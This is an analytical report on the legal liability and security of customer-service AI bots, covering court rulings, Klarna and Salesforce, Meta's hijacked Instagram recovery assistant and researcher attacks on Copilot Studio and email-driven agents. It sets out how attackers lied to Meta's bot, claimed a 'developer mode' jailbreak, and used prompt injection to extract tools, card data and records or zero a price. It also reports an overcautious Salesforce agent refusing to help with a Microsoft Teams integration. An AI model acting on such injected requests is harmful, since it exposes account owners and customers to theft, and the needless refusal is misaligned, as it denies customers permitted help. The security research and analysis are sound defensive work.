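Unlike Air Canada, a Chinese company won a case over a promise made by its chatbot, a general-purpose AI app. A user named Liang had asked the app about university admissions. It gave false information about a campus, insisted on it, and wrote that Liang would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the Hangzhou Internet Court held in December 2025 that the promise did not express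 the company's will and that Liang could not reasonably rely on it. Nobody appealed. The court stressed that a general-purpose app faces unpredictable questions from every field of knowledge. That is less true of an airline's bot answering questions about the airline's own fares, so the ruling probably offers shops and airlines little protection.

The clearest binding rule is a California statute, AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the fault, so the law doesn't make companies liable for every wrong answer. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no American decision comparable to Moffatt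 or Hamm as of June 2026.

In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another firm supplied it. It adds that breaches of consumer law can cost up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The guidance is not binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out, but the consumer law behind it is.

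A bot without tools can therefore still commit the company. Air Canada's bot cost the airline $812.02 without a refund tool. A refund tool can pay a dishonest customer within seconds, whereas a wrong answer costs money only if a customer relies on it and then persists, which took Moffatt 15 months. That gives a company time to correct the mistake or settle. But the bot may have given the same wrong answer to every customer who asked the same question, and the company may not know how many did.

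### Disclaimers and fixed answers

The obvious precaution is a notice that the bot may be wrong, and such notices have helped in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, an American defamation case about a false statement by ChatGPT, the court gave weight to OpenAI's explicit warnings that its output may be inaccurate. According to the law firm Benesch, the court thought these warnings showed that a reasonable reader would not take the output as fact. The Hangzhou court also counted it in the company's favour that the app displayed notices on its welcome page and in its interface.

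Both cases involved general-purpose assistants. A customer who asks an airline's bot about the airline's rules has better reason to expect a correct answer, and the Hamm court refused to assume that customers know to check. Hinojosa argues that standard disclaimers should not protect companies at all, because they undercut the trust that customers are invited to place in an official service channel. Disclaimers also have a practical drawback, since a bot saves customers little work if they have to verify every answer on another page.

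A narrower notice would probably protect a company better. A shop could state beside the chat window that the bot cannot agree prices or discounts and that only the price at checkout counts. That would weaken a customer's claim that the bot had apparent authority to offer an 80 percent discount, while still letting customers trust the bot about opening hours. It would not have helped Air Canada, whose bot misdescribed a discount that the airline did offer. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) also recommends carefully drafted limits on liability in the contract. It is less clear how far such limits work against consumers, and the tribunal did not test this because Air Canada did not provide its tariff.

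A company can also write the answers to risky questions itself and have the bot return them word for word. Aesthetify did something similar after the complaint, instructing the bot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist and adding a filter that removed the word from its replies. The Hamm court considered this so easy that the company should have done it before launch.

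Fixed answers stop a bot from making things up, but they can still be wrong. If Air Canada's bot was returning a stored sentence, that sentence was wrong. Someone has to update each answer whenever the policy changes. Fixed text also handles individual cases badly, such as how a rule applies to a ticket with one flight already used. And a crude filter can block true statements along with false ones. Aesthetify's website had advertised that some of its other doctors, past or present, were specialists, but the bot could no longer use that word, even when a patient reasonably asked about it.

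## What a restricted bot costs in service: Klarna and Salesforce

Aesthetify lost little by banning one word from its bot's answers. It is harder to tell what a company loses when its bot isn't allowed to act or to decide what to do next, because customers may wait for a person or give up. Klarna and Salesforce have both spoken fairly openly about where language models served customers badly. Klarna is a Swedish payments company best known for letting shoppers pay later, and Salesforce is an American company that sells customer-management software.

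### Klarna's figures

In early 2024, Klarna launched an assistant built on OpenAI's models and announced that it could manage refunds, returns, cancellations, disputes and invoice errors. This suggests considerable power to make transactions, but managing a refund can mean paying it, opening a request or explaining how to ask for one, and these carry very different risks.

OpenAI's *Klarna*, a promotional page, repeats the company's figures for its assistant's first month. The assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent. Customers were about as satisfied as they were with human agents. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024. The company was heading for a stock market listing when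 it reported these figures, and had good reason to present itself as a leader in AI.

The assistant grew out of a tool for settling disputes. In Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a 2024 podcast by an investor in both Klarna and OpenAI, Siemiatkowski describes a typical dispute. A customer says a package never came, the merchant says it was shipped, and Klarna has to gather the evidence and decide who bears the cost. This is the case of the missing kettle with a third party added. The tool helped Klarna's staff make these decisions, and after using it for about two months, they had run out of cases. The same team then began automating answers to customers.

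The comparison with human agents makes the assistant look better than it is. Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive (2025) that the assistant takes the simple, frequent requests. Human agents therefore get the harder ones, which would take longer and leave more customers dissatisfied even if the bot were no better than they are. Siemiatkowski says human agents are also slower because they often handle several chats at once and keep each customer waiting between replies. The bot's advantage in reply speed is real, but it has little to do with how well the bot understands a problem.

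Klarna's accounts also raise doubts about the savings. Its customer-service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, according to CX Dive. Fintech Takes (2025), a newsletter that examined the company's listing documents, found that much of the decline came before the assistant. Spending on customer service and operations fell by $47 million (16 percent) between 2022 and 2023, and by $37 million (15 percent) in 2024, when the assistant was running. The accounts do not show the sudden drop one might expect from software doing the work of 700 people. The assistant may still have saved money, since the earlier savings might otherwise have run out and Klarna's business was growing. The dispute tool may also have contributed to the first fall.

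### The turn back to people

Siemiatkowski said in the 2024 podcast that the new service was not consistently worse in any way, although he conceded that it did not resolve many complex queries well. About 30 percent of customers did not use the bot, and the first thing they typed was most often "Agent". He attributed this to their bad experiences with older chatbots.

By May 2025 Siemiatkowski was less satisfied. He told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Klarna started recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. In September, Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reported that he said the company had "over indexed a little bit" on using AI to cut costs and had spent six months correcting this.

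The change was smaller than many headlines suggested. According to Ivanova, the new scheme had two freelance agents at the time, and a spokesperson described Klarna as "very much still AI-first". The assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries. According to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025), Siemiatkowski said in November 2025 that the assistant did the work of more than 850 people and had saved $60 million. He also said he did not think hiring was the right approach for the company at that point.

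Siemiatkowski cited quality, cost and customers who want to talk to a person as Klarna's reasons, and did not mention manipulation. This is weak evidence, because a payments company about to sell shares would be unlikely to disclose that customers were tricking its bot. Klarna's remedy is more informative, because a company worried about wrongful refunds would probably have capped them or removed the bot's refund tool, whereas Klarna hired people for customers the bot could not help.

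One outside test also suggests that the assistant did too little rather than too much. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer whom Ivanova quotes, tried it in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person. He praised it for not making things up but called it "basically" a filter in front of customer support. This was one person's experience, and it is hard to reconcile with the assistant handling two-thirds of all chats, unless most customers wanted only information already in the documents. If they did, Klarna could have removed the assistant's powers and kept most of its benefit.

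Klarna still uses AI for routine inquiries and people for complicated ones, according to International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026). On 17 November 2026, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* announced a personal assistant that shops, handles returns and makes bookings through WhatsApp and iMessage. So far only a small group of early users has it, and others can join a waiting list. The assistant doesn't replace the customer-service bot, but its launch suggests Klarna has not concluded that AI should only talk.

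### Why Salesforce turned to scripts

Salesforce doubted whether a model would follow a procedure. Its product Agentforce lets other companies build AI agents, including customer-service bots. In December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president, said the company had been more confident in the models a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, Parulekar cited the models' randomness and tendency to ignore specific instructions.

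When given more than eight instructions, a model began to leave some out, and a customer's unrelated question could make an agent lose track of its task, which Salesforce calls "drift" (Wallstreetcn, 2025). Vivint, a home-security company with 2.5 million customers, had told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation. Sometimes the agent didn't send one, and Cygnus Alpha adds that no error message alerted anyone.

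Nobody had attacked these agents, and a missing survey does little harm, but a missing identity check is more serious. Shrivastava (2026), in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals*, a guide on Salesforce's developer blog, warns that a company can instruct a model to verify customers before it shares order details but cannot guarantee that it will always do so. A dishonest customer can keep starting new conversations until the model skips the check.

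Small lapses also add up over a long procedure. If a model has a 99 percent chance of following each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, it completes all ten about 90 percent of the time. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that 90 percent consistency "is not okay" in financial services or healthcare.

Thattai nevertheless denied that Salesforce had lost trust in language models, and said the company had never considered them sufficient alone. The timing partly supports him. Winkelmeyer (2025), who leads Salesforce's work with outside developers, said that its scripting language, Agent Script, was already in pilot in October 2025, with a public test version due in November. Salesforce was therefore already offering a remedy before The Information reported the problem. Even so, Parulekar's remark amounts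 to an admission that Salesforce had expected more from the models than they delivered.

### Fixed steps and free conversation

An Agent Script program mixes two kinds of instruction. Logic instructions run the same way every time. Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics* recommends them for business rules, running actions and choosing between branches of a procedure. Prompt instructions are plain language that the software sends to the model, which interprets them and decides how to answer the customer. Salesforce advises developers to use prompts where customers could say too many different things to write a rule for each.

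For the kettle, a script could require an order number and proof of identity, check the courier's record, and withhold an automatic refund if the record showed a delivery. The model would interpret "the thing never turned up" as a report of a missing parcel, ask for the order number and explain the outcome. Thattai gives the example of Adecco, a recruitment company that uses a model to talk with job candidates and a fixed workflow to set the steps each candidate goes through.

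Salesforce's scripted bot can still pay refunds, but it can't use discretion. Suppose the courier left the kettle with a neighbour who denies having it. The customer's complaint is genuine, but the order is marked "delivered" and the script doesn't cover this situation. Unless a person takes over, the customer gets nothing. By scripting the decision, the company loses some of the flexibility for which OpenAI recommends language models in refund cases.

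By contrast, Salesforce loosened its rules on what its own support agent could say. Salesforce says that after the agent recommended a competitor's product to a customer, the team instructed it not to discuss competitors. The agent then refused to help customers connect Microsoft Teams to Salesforce, because Microsoft was on the list of competitors. The team replaced the ban with an instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest.

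The two changes are compatible. A company can let the model decide which topics to discuss because a wrong decision usually does little harm, whereas a skipped identity check can expose someone's records. But the looser instruction probably makes the bot easier to persuade, since a customer can always claim that generosity is in the company's interest. The story is also a single anecdote from the company, with no count of how many customers the list had affected.

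### Customers in a loop

*Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found that the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots and that about 37 percent of the population had interacted with one in 2022. It drew on complaints from people stuck in "doom loops", in which a bot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. One customer with a credit card payment due that day got stuck in a loop with the virtual assistant and expected a late fee. Another had received a demand for a debt they said they did not owe, and the chatbot kept telling them to log in to an account they did not have.

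The CFPB also describes a problem that better wording cannot solve. A customer who disputes a transaction is saying that the bank's record is wrong, and a bot that can only read out the record can at best pass the dispute to someone with the power to correct it.

The complaints do not show how common these problems were, because satisfied customers have no reason to write to a regulator. Much of the industry also still used rule-based bots, and some of those could already act on a customer's account. Capital One's, for example, could pay a bill or lock a card. A working link to a person would also have prevented the card customer's late fee, so the assistant's failure to take the payment was only part of the problem.

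In the third quarter of 2025, Qualtrics, which sells customer-experience software and AI agents, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries. Its *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit. That was the worst result for any use of AI in the survey, 13 percentage points above the average, according to Zdatny's *2026 Consumer Experience Trends Report*.

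Qualtrics calls this a failure rate, but it also means that more than four in five users noticed some benefit. Qualtrics also found that only 35 percent of consumers worldwide say AI support solves their problem, according to CX Today's *Qualtrics Finds Cynicism Around AI Threatens Customer Loyalty*. Both results can be right, since an immediate answer at midnight is convenient even if it doesn't solve the problem. Neither result separates bots that can act from bots that can only talk, so customers may have been disappointed by what the bot couldn't do, by poor answers or by the lack of a person. Zdatny recommends letting capable AI agents handle simple transactions and having people, assisted by AI, deal with complex problems, which is much the same division that Klarna arrived at.

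### How much a company gives up

A company could measure the loss in service directly by randomly assigning similar customers to its bot with or without tools, then counting how many in each group had their problem solved and did not need to come back. The figures from Klarna, Salesforce, the CFPB and Qualtrics do not come from such a test. The 32 percent of queries that DPD's bot resolved also can't be compared directly with the two-thirds of chats that Klarna's handled, because a handled chat is not necessarily a solved problem and people ask a parcel company different things than they ask a payments company.

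Klarna's claims allow a rough upper estimate of what it would lose by limiting its assistant to talk. At 2.3 million conversations a month, $40 million a year is about $1.45 per conversation, and Klarna would lose all of that if a talk-only bot saved nothing. One wrongful refund of $60 would cancel the savings from about 41 conversations. A bot that can make transactions would therefore save more than a talk-only bot as long as fewer than 2.4 percent of its conversations ended in such a refund, not counting those that human staff would also have paid. With an older estimate for chatbots that the CFPB cites, about $0.70 saved per interaction, the limit falls to 1.2 percent. The true limit is lower still, because a talk-only bot also saves money by answering questions. A company could probably stay below it if wrongful refunds were occasional accidents, but not if a method of obtaining them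 spread among its customers.

A bot that can't make transactions mainly wastes customers' time, provided they can reach a person. On Klarna's figures, a customer who needs a simple change would spend under 2 minutes with a bot that can make it, and perhaps 13 minutes if they had to go through a talk-only bot and then an agent. Without an agent, customers can end up with a late fee or a dispute that nobody opens. The harm to customers therefore depends heavily on how many people the company keeps to take over from the bot, and a company that installed it to save on staff may not have kept enough.

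## Meta's account-recovery assistant and the hijacked Instagram accounts

In September 2024, users who had lost their accounts to hackers alleged in their *Class Action Complaint* (2024) that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did nothing for them because it had laid off so much of its support team in late 2022 and early 2023. They cited a letter in which state attorneys general told Meta that complaints about account takeovers had risen by 270 to 740 percent in a year. In 2026, Meta gave an AI assistant the power to let locked-out users back into their accounts, and attackers used it to take over thousands of Instagram accounts.

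### What Meta promised

Meta admitted in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (4 December 2025) that its support had not always met expectations, and said it was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook. It also promised faster and simpler account recovery. Its systems had become better at recognising a user's usual device and familiar locations, and users could now take a selfie video as further proof of identity. Meta reported that its success rate in recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30 percent in relative terms that year, but did not give the rate itself.

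Meta launched the assistant on 19 March in every country where its AI was already available (Meta, 2026). The company promised "a solution — not just a suggestion", typically in under five seconds. On Facebook the assistant could reset passwords and change profile settings, and Meta planned to add such actions on Instagram. The assistant also helped people who could not log in to either service, starting with "select cases" in the US and Canada.

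In the same announcement, Meta presented AI as a defence against hijackers. In its example, a system had stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta also said that it was "rigorously testing each of these AI systems". Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) contrasts this assurance with the hijackings that followed. Meta's statement appears in a passage mostly about removing harmful content, so it is unclear how much of the testing covered the support assistant.

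Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the tool that failed was High Touch Support, which it describes as an AI-assisted system for people locked out of Instagram. News reports treat the tool as part of the assistant launched in March, but the letter does not explain how the two are related.

### From 17 April to 31 May

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Some people may have known about the flaw earlier. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, the security blog The CyberSec Guru traced the first mention of it on the messaging service Telegram to late March, which would be less than two weeks after the launch.

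The takeovers became conspicuous on Friday 29 May. The Decoder reports that Meta released an emergency fix that same evening, and Ars Technica's *Hackers duped Meta AI support chatbot to steal celebrity Instagram accounts* (2026) gives the same date. But Meta told the attorneys general that it discovered the flaw on 31 May and disabled the tool the same day. These accounts conflict, unless the first fix was a stopgap that Meta applied before it understood the cause. Krebs on Security (2026), relying on The CyberSec Guru, says only that the patch came over the weekend, which would fit Sunday 31 May. Meta's date probably deserves more weight because it appears in a letter to regulators signed by one of the company's lawyers, although it also makes Meta's response look immediate.

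On Monday 1 June, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* brought the story to a wide audience, and Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue. Meta sent its notices to the attorneys general that Friday.

Meta told Maine in its notice that 20,225 people were affected, including 30 in that state. It counted another 37 in Nebraska. The two states have about 1 percent of the US population but only a third of a percent of the affected users, so the total probably includes many people in other countries. The total covers accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a code from a phone or app as well as the password. Someone had reset each account's password through the tool, and an unauthorised person had probably got in.

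Meta calls its count an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, which first reported the notice, calls it a minimum. Meta's description better fits the number of accounts attackers entered. But the tool may have sent more wrongful reset links than Meta counted, because the count leaves out accounts with two-factor authentication, on which attackers also triggered resets.

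The best-known hijacked Instagram accounts belonged to the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora, and John Bentivegna, chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Hackers posted pro-Iranian images on Bentivegna's account and on the White House account, which had been dormant since 2017. Meta confirmed that the White House account had been hacked but disputed that the hackers had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

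Other attackers wanted money. Short usernames, many of which Instagram's earliest users claimed, can sell for six figures. The Decoder reports that two of the stolen names had a combined market value of more than $1 million, though nobody has confirmed a sale at that price. Stealing such names used to take more skill or better connections. A thief might trick the owner into revealing a password, or bribe someone at a phone company to transfer the owner's number. The Next Web says a takeover with Meta's tool took minutes, though that covers only the time needed to repeat a known method. Nobody has said how long it took to find the method.

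### The missing check

When someone forgets a password, a website normally asks for the username and sends a reset link to the email address it has on file. Only someone who can read that mailbox can use the link, so access to the mailbox serves as proof of identity. Meta's tool let the person chatting supply the address. Meta says the system should have rejected any address that did not match the account, but it sent the link to the new address.

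The system sent a one-time code to the new email address, and the person in the chat had to send the code back. This proved only that the person could read email sent to that address, which the attackers controlled. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that TechCrunch, a technology news site, confirmed that the mailbox in one of the hackers' videos had received a code.

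The code that sends the link should have looked up the account's stored address, compared it with the one from the chat, and refused to send the link if they differed. Meta could also have designed the function to accept only a username and look up the address itself. The model could not then have passed on a stranger's address, whatever the stranger wrote.

In the hackers' videos, the bot links the new address to the account before allowing the reset. If the system worked that way, a comparison made just before the reset would have found a match, because the attacker's address would already have been on file. Meta would therefore also need a check before anyone can add an address. In its letter, Meta promises to compare addresses with "existing account information" before any reset, which may cover this, but it does not discuss adding addresses.

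Meta seems to have relied partly on location instead. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), attackers had to appear to be in the same place as the account's owner, so they used a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from. It makes sense to treat an unfamiliar location as suspicious, but a match proves very little, because a large city has millions of people and anyone can pretend to be there. The VPN probably also weakened the monitoring that Meta had advertised in March, because the login no longer appeared to come from somewhere new and the password change came through Meta's own recovery tool.

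### Prompt injection, confused deputy or ordinary bug

The Decoder calls the attack essentially a prompt injection, because a language model cannot reliably distinguish a harmless request from a malicious instruction. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified as one, and that Meta's mistake was to connect a support bot to a system that allowed an account takeover in a single step. Meta wrote in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". A spokesperson told Gizmodo (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached Through Its AI Support*) that some internal checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

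Willison's view fits the known facts better than The Decoder's. Meta built this tool to send reset links to people who asked for them, and the attackers asked for one and lied about whose account it was. As far as anyone outside Meta knows, they did not have to make the model ignore a rule. As with the missing kettle, separating instructions from data would not have exposed the lie.

The CyberSec Guru, a blog, described a second method that is closer to a jailbreak. It said that attackers using Facebook's recovery process had persuaded the assistant that it was in a special developer mode, and that Meta had not yet fixed this. Meta does not seem to have confirmed that the method worked, and the 20,225 accounts in its notice relate to the Instagram tool.

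The CyberSec Guru also called the Instagram attack a textbook case of a confused deputy, and here its argument is good. The recovery tool has the right to reset almost anyone's password, because almost anyone may need its help. When a stranger with no right to the Obama White House account asked to reset its password, the system used the tool's rights without checking whether the stranger had any. This reading does not conflict with Meta's, because the bug was the missing check, which would have made an ordinary web form a confused deputy as well.

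A more cautious model might have prevented some of the thefts by refusing to continue when someone asked for help with a famous account from a brand-new email address. But a hijacker who is refused can open another chat, and many real owners also write from new addresses because they have lost their old ones. If Meta's explanation is right, it was also reasonable for the model to pass the address along, since other software was supposed to reject a wrong one. Ordinary code can easily compare two email addresses, and it gives the same result every time.

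Meta has an obvious interest in blaming a bug, which it can fix, instead of an assistant it has spent months promoting. Nobody outside the company has published an examination of the code. Still, Meta made its claim in letters to regulators, and it promised to repair the email check without mentioning any retraining of the model. The hackers' videos also support Meta's claim, because a plain request would probably not have been enough if the email check had been working.

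This excuses Meta less than the company's wording suggests. Meta chose to let strangers reach a tool that could reset passwords, and it evidently failed to test what happened when someone entered the wrong email address, which is about the first thing a tester would try. An AI system can work as intended and still be unsafe to release if nobody has checked that the software behind it refuses the requests it should.

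The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity, and many would have. But attackers also trick human support staff into giving them access to accounts, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security. An agent using the same faulty software might have sent some of the same links. The bot probably did more harm by letting attackers work at scale, since it was available at all hours and an approach that worked in one chat was likely to work in the next. Attackers took over as many as 460 accounts a day on average, and a human support team might have become suspicious of so many similar requests.

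### Conflicting reports

Two-factor authentication appears to have kept the attackers out of accounts that used it, although early reports said otherwise. The Decoder wrote that attackers bypassed it entirely, and CPO Magazine reported that some victims said the same. But according to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video on Telegram said their method had failed against every account with an extra login step. Their admission is fairly credible, because people showing off an exploit have no reason to understate it. Meta said the same in its letter, and on 10 June Engadget corrected its article to say that attackers had triggered password resets on protected accounts but had not got into them.

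Some victims may have mistaken a password reset for a takeover. If a stranger resets the password on an account protected by two-factor authentication, the owner gets an alarming email and the old password stops working, but the stranger can't log in either. This could explain what happened to Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for finding unreleased features in apps, when the password on Wong's main account changed without Wong's knowledge. It doesn't explain Wong's other report, described in Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, that someone had taken a secondary account with a four-letter name even though two-factor authentication was on.

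Meta's count includes only accounts without two-factor authentication, so it can't show whether that protection stopped the attack. The attackers may have reached Wong's account by another route. Two-factor authentication most likely stopped the method shown in the videos, though there is at least one serious report that something got past it.

Wong's report also raises the question of whether Meta had fixed the flaw, because both incidents happened after Stone said it had. More users reported losing their accounts on Tuesday 2 June, and people in the Telegram channels told TechCrunch that the method still worked. Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, was among those who said hackers had taken their accounts. Members of one Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed a button from the app and left the service behind it running, so anyone who could write a short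 program could still reach it.

That would be a serious failure, but the evidence for it is thin. Meta was forcing affected users through a security check at the time and telling them to choose new passwords, which a worried owner could mistake for a hijacking. The Next Web mentions that sales of stolen usernames continued after the announced fix, but thieves can keep selling names they already have. However, a Meta employee should be better able than most people to tell whether an account has been hacked.

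### Why recovery is the hardest power to grant

A customer who asks a shop's bot for a refund has usually logged in, so the shop's software can restrict the bot to that customer's orders, regardless of what the customer types. A company can't restrict an account-recovery bot to the user's own account in the same way, because a locked-out user hasn't logged in and the company still has to establish whether the account belongs to them.

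The email check would have stopped the Instagram attacks, but it also removes much of the reason for having the assistant. People who can still read the mailbox on file can use an ordinary reset form. Those who need help have either lost access to that mailbox or had a hacker replace the address on file with the hacker's own. In the second case, the reset link goes to the hacker.

The Decoder suggests requiring confirmation from the original email address or from a device that the company has already verified. Either check would help someone whose account was recently hijacked, provided that Meta keeps the old details, but not a user who has lost access to both the email address and the device. A selfie video requires neither, but The CyberSec Guru claims that attackers passed Meta's automated identity check with AI-generated clips based on victims' public Instagram photos. Meta has not confirmed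 this.

Whatever proof a company asks for, some owners will therefore fail the test and some thieves will pass it, and a stricter test will stop more thieves but lock out more owners. A better model may weigh the evidence more accurately, but it can't create evidence that the user doesn't have. With refunds, a company can accept some mistakes and cap the amount of each one. The harm from giving a thief control of an Instagram account is harder to limit, because the thief can read the owner's private messages, post in the owner's name and perhaps get into linked services.

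The mistake is also slow to undo. Meta's assistant was supposed to respond within seconds, but manual review of a disputed account takes days, according to The CyberSec Guru, and by then a thief may have resold the username. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. One user quoted by CPO Magazine spent six hours trying and got four broken links from Meta's support AI.

### Remedies and the question of a return

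On 31 May, Meta disabled the recovery tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled the reset links that the tool had already sent. It also required a new identity check on every account that might have been affected. According to the Maine listing, the date for notifying users was 19 June, nearly three weeks after the discovery, and Meta did not offer them identity-theft protection. Before filing the notice, Meta had objected to calling the incident a data breach because nobody had broken into its systems, which was accurate in a narrow sense, since the attackers had not needed to.

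Meta said it would repair the email check before relaunching the tool and was reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) describes the review as an audit of all Meta's platforms. Meta is not known to have published the results.

It is unclear whether the tool has returned. In September 2026, *Customer support*, Meta's product page for the assistant, still advertised password resets and help with regaining access to accounts. It listed these as available on Facebook and "coming soon to Instagram", with help for logged-out users starting with select cases in the US and Canada. Meta had used nearly the same words in March, so it may not have updated the page since then. The spokesperson told Gizmodo that Meta had addressed the underlying cause, which suggests that Meta could meet its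 own condition for a relaunch, but it does not appear to have announced one.

Turning off a dangerous tool does not help people who can't get into their accounts. TechRadar's *It feels almost sick to me* describes how Jasmine Ault woke to find that Meta had permanently disabled her Facebook and Instagram accounts, which held 20 years of photos and contacts. Even after she paid for faster service, she could reach only a chatbot that couldn't fix the problem. A password reset would not have helped, because Meta had closed the accounts itself. She needed someone who could reconsider that decision, but Meta had rejected her appeal within minutes.

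## What security researchers found in support agents: Copilot Studio, bunq and bug bounties

Criminals found the flaw in Meta's recovery tool before the company did, but security researchers were the first to find flaws in several other support agents. Some researchers built their own agent and then broke it. This proves that a flaw is possible, but not how many companies have it, because the researchers chose the data, tools and instructions. Others found weaknesses in bots that companies were already using, which is stronger evidence. Most of these researchers work for firms that sell protection against the problems they describe, so they often claim more than they demonstrated.

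### A price the customer could edit

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for building AI agents without programming. An employee describes the agent's job in plain English and connects the agent to the company's data. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that researchers at the security firm Tenable built on the platform. They filled a file with invented customers and card details, wrote restrictive instructions, and gave the agent tools to create, look up and update reservations.

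The agent at first refused to say which tools it had, but it listed them all when the researchers reworded the request, based on a known prompt injection. They then asked directly for reservations 23 to 25, and the agent returned all three with the card details. The researchers had given it a tool that fetches only one reservation at a time, expecting this to keep customers to a single record at a time, but the agent called the tool once for each reservation.

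Even if the limit had worked, it would have protected nobody, because the tool accepted any reservation number from any user. A thief could have tried the numbers one by one.

The researchers then used another prompt injection to get the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. A reservation in a file like this is one row, with separate fields for the dates, number of guests and price. The agent had a tool for updating reservations because customers need to change their dates and sometimes the number of guests, but the tool had permission to change every field in the row, including the price.

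A company that wants to let customers change their reservation dates can easily end up with an agent that can change any part of a reservation. In Tenable's setup, no software limited the agent to changing dates, so the only possible protection for the price was the agent's instructions. Tenable recommends restricting write access to particular fields, even if that means splitting up the company's data.

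Nobody travelled for free. A real booking would normally go through a payment system, which might have flagged a $1,000 trip that now cost nothing, and a travel company has good reasons not to keep card details where a chatbot can read them. Tenable's researchers introduced these weaknesses on purpose, or at least had no reason to avoid them.

Real companies seem to make similar mistakes. Microsoft (2026) lists ten configuration mistakes that it repeatedly sees in its customers' agents. Some agents let anyone with the link use them without logging in. Others can email whatever address the model chooses. Some run on the login of the employee who built them, so every user gets that employee's permissions. If an accounts manager publishes a support agent built this way, that single setting makes the agent a confused deputy, and a stranger in the chat may be able to access whatever the manager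 can.

Microsoft explains that employees often use their own login for convenience while testing and then forget to change it. It gives no figures for how common any of the mistakes are, and its main example is a help desk agent for a company's own staff. Microsoft also has an interest in blaming its customers' settings instead of its platform, and in recommending its own security software to find the mistakes. Still, these are the shortcuts one would expect from busy people who are not programmers.

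Security specialists call the general problem excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives three causes: tools that can do too much, permissions that reach too far, and too much freedom to act without approval. The definition comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* uses the example of an extension that summarises a user's email. The extension only needs to read messages, so it should not be able to send or delete them.

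### An agent that answered every email

An agent that can both read customer records and send email is riskier still. In October 2024, Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Clients sent their requests to a mailbox. The agent read each one, looked up the client's earlier projects, decided which consultant should handle it, and emailed that person the details.

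*AgentFlayer*, a two-part account by Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security company Zenity, describes a simplified replica of this agent. The researchers gave the replica a file showing which employee looked after which customer, access to customer records in Salesforce, and a tool for sending email. Anyone could email it, and every message triggered it without a person seeing the message first.

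The researchers' first emails got the replica to name its data sources and list its tools. The second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how further emails got it to send back the whole file and then customer records. Zenity calls this an indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrived by email. But ordinary customers also contacted this agent by email, so the attacker did much the same as someone typing commands into a chat window.

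The demonstration produced a file of about ten rows and a reply containing dozens of records, as many as fitted into one email, though Zenity Labs describes the result as the theft of the company's entire customer database. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, adds that the records came from a Salesforce test environment, so no real customer lost anything. An attacker could presumably have kept sending emails until they had the whole database, unless someone noticed.

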